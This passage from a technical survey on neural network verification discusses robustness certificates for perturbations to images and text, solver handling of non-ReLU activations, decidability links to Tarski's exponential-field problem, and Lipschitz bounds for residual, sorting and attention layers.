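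This makes the query easy to write, but it treats the 5,376 pixel values as independent when a single camera position determines them all. If the ranges are correct, a proof still covers every camera position in the movement, but a counterexample may be an image that no camera position produces, like the pair 0.7 and 0.3 in the brightness example. The ranges also widen quickly as the camera moves. The benchmark's example movements are a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or backwards and a rotation of 0.00025 degrees, both far smaller than a real robot's movements. The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the scan and of the program that projects it into images.

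The safeNLP benchmark does something similar with text. It contains questions such as whether the user is talking to a robot, which a chatbot should recognise however they are phrased. It also includes variants of each sentence, made by changing characters and words and by having a language model rephrase it. A language model converts each variant into a vector, and the query covers the smallest box that contains the vectors for one sentence. A proof shows that the classifier labels every point in the box correctly. However, most points in the box correspond to no sentence, and a new paraphrase may fall outside it. The variants were also meant to keep the original meaning, but the proof does not check that they do.

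### Brightness, occlusion and shifts on every possible image

VHAGaR, the global robustness verifier by Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, supports six kinds of change besides l_inf perturbations, including brightness, occlusion and translation. It encodes how the change affects each pixel, so it does not have to replace the change with a box. As with l_inf perturbations, the guarantee covers every possible image whose margin exceeds the computed threshold.

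One test placed a black 3 × 3 square at the centre of an MNIST image. VHAGaR found the exact confidence threshold above which the square can never make a convolutional network misclassify a 2 as a 3. Neither Marabou nor a plain mixed-integer encoding found it within the three-hour limit. Sampling gave a threshold only a third as high, and relying on it would have meant wrongly declaring many images safe.

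The user has to judge whether the formula matches the real situation. Adding the same number to every pixel is a crude model of lighting, since real light also casts shadows and changes colours. A result verified for a black square at the centre does not cover a grey square, or one in the corner.

### Edit distance for text

Text has no natural l_p norm, because characters are not numbers and inserting one changes the length of the input. The usual measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. Boxes work badly here because, even if we allow only replacements, a box that covers any replacement at any position contains every text of the same length.

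Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, computed a Lipschitz constant for this distance instead. Their classifier turns each character into a vector, applies convolutional layers with ReLUs, adds up the results over all positions and computes the scores. Between layers, the text is a sequence of vectors, so they measure changes with a version of edit distance in which inserting or deleting a vector costs its length and replacing it costs the distance between the old and new vectors. They then bound each step:

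- One edit to the text costs at most M(E), the largest length of any character's vector or distance between any two.
- A convolution multiplies the cost by at most M(K), the sum of the norms of its weight matrices. A changed vector meets each of these matrices once as the convolution slides along the text.
- The last layer multiplies it by at most the norm of the difference between the two classes' weights.

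The product G is a pair constant for edits, so the certified radius is the usual score difference divided by G, rounded down to a whole number. With a difference of 2.5 and G = 1, no two edits can change the label. (If the division gives exactly 2, the scores could tie after two edits, so the safe radius is 1.)

The results below are for networks with one convolutional layer. AG-News contains news texts, and SST-2 contains film reviews. The Fake-News figures come from only 50 texts.

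| Dataset | Accuracy | Certified for one edit | Certified for two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News | 74.80% | 38.80% | 13.93% |
| SST-2 | 69.69% | 18.69% | 1.83% |
| Fake-News | 98.00% | 91.33% | 75.33% |

For single edits, Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tried every possible change, up to 85,686 per text on AG-News. The AG-News network was robust on 62.07% of the texts, and the certificate failed to verify more than a third of those. But the certificate took about 0.01 seconds per text, compared with 29 seconds for trying every change, and trying every pair of edits was not feasible. Limiting the Lipschitz constant also reduces accuracy. On SST-2, accuracy on held-out texts was between 86% and 89% with ordinary training and between 63% and 67% for the constrained networks.

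The method does not cover transformers, the usual networks for language. One obstacle is that they normally group characters into tokens first, and nobody has computed a suitable Lipschitz constant for that step. *CERT-ED* (2024) certifies robustness under the same distance, but its guarantees are only probabilistic because it uses randomized smoothing.

Edit distance is easy to measure but only loosely related to meaning. "The drug is now approved" and "The drug is not approved" are one edit apart, so a certificate of radius 1 for either sentence would guarantee that the classifier gives both the same label. Certified texts on AG-News were longer on average than uncertified ones, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues suggest that one character matters less to the meaning of a long text. For a short message, someone who knows the task should check how a single edit can change the meaning.

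### Learned perceptual distances

For images, researchers have trained distances to match human judgement. The best known, LPIPS, passes two images through a fixed network and compares the values in several of its layers, weighting them using people's judgements of which images look alike.

Nearest prototype classifiers can be certified against such a distance. If an image moves by r, its distance to the nearest prototype of its own class grows by at most r, and its distance to the nearest prototype of another class shrinks by at most r. The label therefore cannot change until r reaches half the difference between the two distances. This argument works for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality. With prototypes at −1, 0 and 1, labelled outer, inner and outer, the certified radius at x = 1 is (1 − 0)/2 = 0.5, the same as in the running classifier.

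Voráček and Hein applied a tighter version of this bound to LPIPS on CIFAR-10. Their classifier reached 80.3% accuracy and 40.5% certified robust accuracy. An earlier network, trained against LPIPS attacks but without certificates, was only 9.8% accurate under attack.

However, l_inf attacks reduced the same classifier's accuracy to 23% at 2/255 and 0% at 8/255. The network inside LPIPS has no useful Lipschitz bound, so the certified radius guarantees nothing about pixels, and a change too small to see can move an image a long way in LPIPS and out of the certified ball. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* states that if the map from images to the space of the prototypes has Lipschitz constant L, a radius of r in that space guarantees a radius of r/L around the image.

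A perceptual certificate is only as meaningful as the distance it uses. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) found that imperceptible changes often reverse which of two images is closer to a third under such a distance, while people's opinions stay the same. Voráček and Hein used LPIPS without the weights learned from human judgements, to allow comparison with earlier work, so the distance they certified is not quite the one fitted to those judgements.

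*LipSim* (2023) defines a perceptual distance between two images that changes by at most r when one of them changes by an l_2 distance of r. This guarantee again depends on the l_2 norm, and it does not prove that the distance matches human judgements of similarity. Only comparisons with those judgements can test that, and they cover a finite number of images.

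## Activations and layers other than ReLU

Katz and colleagues designed Reluplex for ReLUs, but the method works for any piecewise-linear node. A Lipschitz certificate needs only a bound on how fast each layer's output can change with its input.

### Functions made of straight pieces

A leaky ReLU outputs a small fraction of a negative input instead of 0, so the inactive case f = 0 becomes, for example, f = 0.1·b. The absolute value also has two cases, f = b and f = −b, so a single absolute-value node could replace both ReLUs in the running example. For x between −1 and 1, the node's range is 0 to 1, whereas adding the two ReLUs' separate ranges gave 0 to 2.

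Max pooling replaces each small window of values with the largest one. For y = max(x1, x2), Marabou introduces a1 = y − x1 and a2 = y − x2 and requires both to be at least 0. A split adds a1 ≤ 0 to one subproblem, which forces y = x1, and a2 ≤ 0 to the other, which forces y = x2. A window of four values splits into four cases. A solver that accepts only ReLUs can encode the maximum with the identity max(x1, x2) = x1 + ReLU(x2 − x1).

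The sign function outputs 1 if its input b is at least 0, and −1 otherwise. Because the output jumps at b = 0, the negative case needs the strict condition b < 0. A solver without strict inequalities has to use b ≤ 0, which allows both outputs at b = 0. An UNSAT answer is still valid, but a counterexample with b = 0 may not be real, which the user can check by running it through the network.

Quantized networks, which calculate with integers to save memory and power, also use rounding and clipping. Clipping a value to a fixed range has three cases. Rounding has one case for each possible whole-number result, so a wide range of results produces many cases.

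The solver remains complete with all these functions because it can reduce any query to finitely many linear problems. The table shows how Marabou 2.0 handles each one, according to Wu and colleagues.

| Function | Method | Can record a proof of UNSAT |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, absolute value, maximum, sign | Exact case splits | Yes |
| Any "or" of linear constraints | Exact case splits | Yes |
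| Rounding, clipping | Exact case splits | No |
| Sigmoid, tanh | Linear bounds, with refinement | No |
| Softmax, product of two variables | Linear bounds only | No |

If x lies between ℓ < 0 and u > 0, then |x| is at most the larger of −ℓ and u. Shmuel and Katz omit the minus sign, so their printed formula would give an upper bound of 1 for x between −3 and 1, although |−3| = 3.

### Smooth functions

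The sigmoid e^z/(1 + e^z) rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve, and tanh does the same from −1 to 1. No finite set of straight pieces matches such a curve exactly, so a solver bounds it above and below with straight lines.

For inputs between 0 and 2, the sigmoid bends downwards, so the straight line between its endpoints lies below it and any tangent lies above it. With the tangent at 1, the two lines are at most 0.047 apart. If the solver splits the range at 1 and draws new lines in each half, with the tangent at the midpoint, the largest gap falls to 0.012. Each further halving divides the gap by roughly four but never eliminates it, whereas a single split at zero makes the bounds on a ReLU exact.

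Marabou can refine its bounds for sigmoid and tanh where needed, using counterexample-guided abstraction refinement. The solver starts with loose linear bounds. If the query is UNSAT under these bounds, the property holds. Otherwise, the solver finds a candidate solution and compares it with the real function. For a sigmoid node, the candidate might have an input of 1 and an output of 0.70, although the true output is 0.73. The solver then adds tighter linear constraints that exclude this candidate and tries again.

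A softmax in the last layer does not need linear bounds, because it preserves the order of the scores. A softmax inside the network does need them, and Marabou cannot refine them, so the query may remain unsettled if they are too loose.

### Whether the search always ends

If we replace both ReLUs in the running network with sigmoids, the output σ(x) + σ(−x) is exactly 1 for every x, so the property "the output is at most 1" holds. A verifier that bounds each sigmoid separately can never prove this, because however often it splits, the bounds add up to slightly more than 1 somewhere. It can, however, prove that the output is at most 1.001 after finitely many splits.

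A better algorithm could settle this example by algebra, but whether any algorithm can settle every such query depends on an old question in logic. A class of statements is decidable if one algorithm can determine in finite time whether each of them is true. Alfred Tarski showed that statements about real numbers are decidable if they use only addition, multiplication and comparisons, and asked whether they remain decidable when the exponential function is added.

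Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, proved that exact verification of networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU activations is decidable if and only if real arithmetic with exponentials is. Tarski had asked whether that arithmetic is decidable. NLReLU(x) is ln(ReLU(x) + 1).

One direction of the proof translates networks into arithmetic. The constraint y = σ(x) becomes (e^x + 1)·y = e^x, so an algorithm for Tarski's problem would also verify networks. The other direction has to build multiplication and exponentials from activation functions. For x between 0 and 1,

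σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x

where σ⁻¹ and tanh⁻¹ are the inverse functions. For x of at least 1, NLReLU(x − 1) gives ln x directly. With logarithms, a query can express the product c = a·b of positive numbers as ln c = ln a + ln b, and it can express y = e^x as x = ln y.

This second direction needs NLReLU, which few networks use. For networks with only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, the proof shows that a solution to Tarski's problem would be enough, but not that it is necessary. *Verisig* (2018) proves that sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer are decidable under mild assumptions about their parameters.

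Tarski's question of whether the theory of the real exponential field is decidable was still open in September 2026, when *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (2026) described decidability as a conjecture. Macintyre and Wilkie showed that the theory is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture in number theory is true. Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026), in *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, derive the same result in a new way but still assume Schanuel's conjecture.

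*Verisig* notes that the question becomes decidable if every constraint may be off by a small amount δ, which is why the bound of 1.001 above is easier to prove than 1. Isac and colleagues also show how to reduce any query with linear output constraints to whether a slightly larger network can output at least 0. For example, −ReLU(−y1) − ReLU(−y2) is at least 0 exactly when y1 and y2 both are. They note that, with an error tolerance, such questions are NP-complete for sigmoid networks, as exact verification is for ReLU networks.

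A verifier for smooth networks can be sound but has no known guarantee of always finishing. The user should state the property with some slack.

### Choosing where to split a curve

A verifier always splits a ReLU at 0, but a smooth function has no obvious point to split at. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024) address this in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* with GenBaB, which is now part of α,β-CROWN.

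Splitting a range at its midpoint can give looser bounds than splitting it elsewhere. If we split |x| on the range from −3 to 1 at its midpoint, −1, the corner at 0 stays inside the right half, where the linear bounds enclose an area of 2. If we split at 0, the bounds are exact on both halves and the area is 0. For a curve, no split makes both sides exact, so GenBaB looks for the point that minimizes the total area between the upper and lower lines. It does this in advance for a grid of possible ranges and stores the results in a table. During verification it looks up the closest range, which takes almost no time.

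GenBaB chooses which node to split by estimating how much splitting each candidate would improve the final bound, using linear bounds it has already computed.

Products of two variables need the same treatment. If x and y both lie between 0 and 1, the best linear bounds on x·y allow any value from 0 to 0.5 at x = y = 0.5, where the true product is 0.25. Splitting the range of x at 0.5 halves the widest gap, from 0.5 to 0.25. Such products occur in transformers and in LSTMs, networks that process a sequence step by step and carry a memory between steps. In an LSTM, the memory value feeds both a product and a tanh, so GenBaB adds up the areas for both when it chooses the split point.

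GenBaB's gains were largest for strongly curved functions. On a network with sine activations, it raised the share of verified queries from 4% to 60%. GenBaB can also verify a network combined with nonlinear equations, such as those for power flow in an electricity grid.

### Convolutional networks and Conv-Reluplex

A convolution computes weighted sums, so it needs only linear equations, and max pooling needs only case splits. A Reluplex query can therefore describe a whole convolutional network, but the size of the query makes it hard to solve.

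In *Conv-Reluplex*, Xu, Li and colleagues reduce the size of the problem by giving Reluplex only the fully connected layers at the end of the network. They run an image through the convolutional and pooling layers, store the resulting features, and use Reluplex to check whether any features within δ of the stored ones receive a different label. If Reluplex finds such a counterexample, the program tries to construct an image that would produce those features. An unpooling step adjusts the values before each pooling layer, and a deconvolution step solves linear constraints for pixel values between 0 and 1. If those constraints have no solution, the program discards the counterexample.

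For one handwritten 6, the final layers were robust at δ = 0.2. At 0.3 they classified some features as 5, and at 0.5 they classified others as 8.

δ limits changes in the features, not the pixels, so these results do not establish a robust radius for the image. An UNSAT answer would imply one if we also had an l_inf Lipschitz constant K for the earlier layers. A pixel change of at most δ/K would then move the features by at most δ, so the label would not change. For instance, with δ = 0.2 and K = 10, the guaranteed pixel radius would be 0.02. Xu and colleagues do not compute K.

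A SAT answer has a similar gap, because the features may correspond to no image at all, or to one far from the original. Nothing in the deconvolution step keeps the pixels close to their old values. The unpooling rule can also fail, because it lowers values that are too high but never raises any. If a window contains 1, 1, 5 and 6 and the counterexample needs a maximum of 7, the rule leaves the maximum at 6. Users therefore need to run every generated image through the full network and measure its distance from the original.

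The images may still be useful for training. Xu and colleagues retrained the network on a mixture of ordinary digits and 300 generated images of the digits 1, 3 and 6. Its accuracy on other generated images rose from 0% to 99.65%, while its accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 94.98% to 94.89%. But the generated test images came from the same generator as the training images, so this is little evidence of robustness to other attacks. A current verifier that handles the entire network is the better choice for a proof about pixels.

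### What ReLU costs a Lipschitz certificate

The product bound works for any activation function with a known Lipschitz constant. ReLU, leaky ReLU, absolute value and tanh have constant 1, and the sigmoid has constant 1/4. The sign function has no Lipschitz constant because it jumps. Computing the bound involves no search, so smooth functions cause no problem with termination. For the running network with sigmoids, the bound is √2 · 1/4 · √2 = 0.5, which is valid but loose because the network's output never changes.

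A different disadvantage of ReLU appeared when scaling both layers of the running network to norm 1 halved its output to |x|/2. The certified radius at x = 1 was then half the true distance to the boundary. Brau and colleagues explain that the distance to the decision boundary has a steepest slope of exactly 1 almost everywhere, so an ideal score, which equals this distance, must have the same slope. The function |x| − 0.5 has this property.

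Anil, Lucas and Grosse proved in *Sorting out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (2019) that a ReLU network with a single output and layers of spectral norm at most 1 must be linear if its gradient has length 1 at almost every input. To compute the gradient, we multiply the last layer's weights by 1 for each active node and 0 for each inactive node, then by the previous layer's weights, and so on back to the first layer. The last layer's weights have length at most 1, and none of these steps can increase it, so if the final length is 1, no inactive node can have removed anything. Every node in the last hidden layer with a non-zero output weight must therefore be active at almost every input, which means it passes on its input unchanged. We can then merge the last two layers into one and repeat the argument until only a linear function remains.

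The theorem also covers other activations that act on each value separately, never decrease, and have Lipschitz constant 1, such as tanh. It does not cover the absolute value, which decreases for negative inputs.

### Recovering |x| by sorting

The MinMax activation, which the networks of Leino and colleagues use, sorts values in pairs. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it loses no length. In the running network scaled to norm 1, the two hidden nodes receive x/√2 and −x/√2. After sorting, the larger is |x|/√2 and the smaller is −|x|/√2. Output weights of 1/√2 and −1/√2, which also form a layer of norm 1, then give

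|x|/2 + |x|/2 = |x|

The product bound is now exactly 1, and the certificate at x = 1 has the full radius of 0.5.

Anil and colleagues also proved that, on any closed and bounded set of inputs, networks that sort in pairs can approximate every single-output function with Lipschitz constant 1 as closely as desired, while their layer norms still guarantee a constant of 1. The theorem limits the l_inf norm of every layer after the first, so it does not cover networks that instead limit every layer's spectral norm, as most l_2 certificates do. It also does not limit the size of the network or show that training will find it.

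### Recovering |x| with a residual block

A residual block can produce the same function with ReLU:

x + 2·ReLU(−x) = |x|

Some residual blocks have the form x − c·Wᵀ·ReLU(Wx + b), where c is positive. The usual Lipschitz bound for a residual block is 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of the added part, which gives 3 when W = −1, b = 0 and c = 2. A better bound uses the fact that any change in the added part opposes the change in x.

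Suppose two inputs differ by the vector d, and the ReLU outputs differ by p. Each ReLU output changes in the same direction as its input and by no more, so the dot product of p and Wd is at least ‖p‖². The squared difference between the block's outputs is therefore

‖d − c·Wᵀp‖² ≤ ‖d‖² − 2c·‖p‖² + c²·‖W‖²·‖p‖²

If c·‖W‖² is at most 2, the last two terms add up to at most 0, so the block's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. In the example, c·‖W‖² is exactly 2.

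Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025) proved in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* that networks of such ReLU residual blocks can approximate any one-output function with Lipschitz constant 1 on a bounded region, if their width and depth can grow. A fixed width is enough if suitable linear layers are placed between the blocks. The limitation of ordinary networks therefore comes from passing everything through ReLU at each layer, rather than from ReLU itself.

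Both approximation theorems concern a single output, whereas a classifier has one score per class. We could build a separate network for each score, but the difference between two such scores can change by up to 2r when the input moves by r. If the whole score vector had Lipschitz constant 1, the difference could change by at most √2·r, so the certificates would be about 41% larger for the same margins.

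### Why ordinary attention has no Lipschitz constant

A transformer represents its input as a list of vectors called tokens, which may stand for pieces of text or patches of an image. Its attention layers replace each token with a weighted average of all the tokens. In ordinary (dot-product) attention, the weight of token j in the average for token i is proportional to e raised to the dot product of the two. (Real networks first multiply the tokens by learned matrices.) According to Brau and colleagues, attention is the only standard layer without a finite Lipschitz constant.

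Three tokens with one number each are enough to see why. Let them be h, t and −t. The new value of the first token is

(h·e^(h²) + t·e^(ht) − t·e^(−ht)) / (e^(h²) + e^(ht) + e^(−ht))

At h = 0 all three weights are equal and the result is 0. The slope with respect to h at that point is (1 + 2t²)/3, which is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100, and grows without limit as t increases. A tiny change in the first token shifts weight between two tokens that are far apart, so the average moves a long way. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proves the general result.

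If every token stays within a fixed distance of zero, the Lipschitz constant of self-attention is finite, but it can grow with the square of that distance. Multiplying such bounds over many layers soon gives a bound too large to be useful for certification.

### Attention with a finite constant

Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with the negative squared distance between tokens, so that distant tokens get almost no weight. In the example, the slope at h = 0 becomes

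(1 + 4t²·e^(−t²)) / (1 + 2·e^(−t²))

which never exceeds 1.65, whatever the value of t. This has a price. Their proof requires the same learned matrix for both tokens in each comparison, which restricts what the layer can express. Their l_2 bound also grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of tokens, so long inputs get weaker certificates.

*LipsFormer* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) instead scales the vectors inside the attention layer to a length of about 1, so that neither the dot products nor the averages can become large. Such scaling must add a small constant to the squared length to avoid dividing by zero. With a constant of 10^−6, this step can still magnify changes near zero by a factor of 1,000, and a finite Lipschitz constant is useful for certification only if it is also small. LipsFormer also replaces the usual normalization layers and shrinks the residual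 branches. It is designed to make training more stable and does not provide robustness certificates.

### Transformers and attention-free networks

Unbounded inputs are not a problem for a solver because each query covers a bounded region. Within that region, linear bounds can enclose the products and the softmax in an attention layer, and GenBaB can split these operations where the bounds are too loose. Ladner and colleagues list transformers among the architectures that α,β-CROWN supports. The 2026 competition again included vit_2023, a benchmark of vision transformers with only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters.

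LipNeXt's ImageNet networks, which have one or two billion parameters and use no attention, are more than 10,000 times that size. The guarantees differ, since the solver checks a box around one input and doesn't need the network to have a small Lipschitz constant, while LipNeXt's design provides l_2 certificates for any input. Still, anyone who needs certificates for a large image classifier currently has good reason to choose an architecture without attention. Verifying an existing transformer will require bound propagation, and users can expect complete answers only if the transformer is small.
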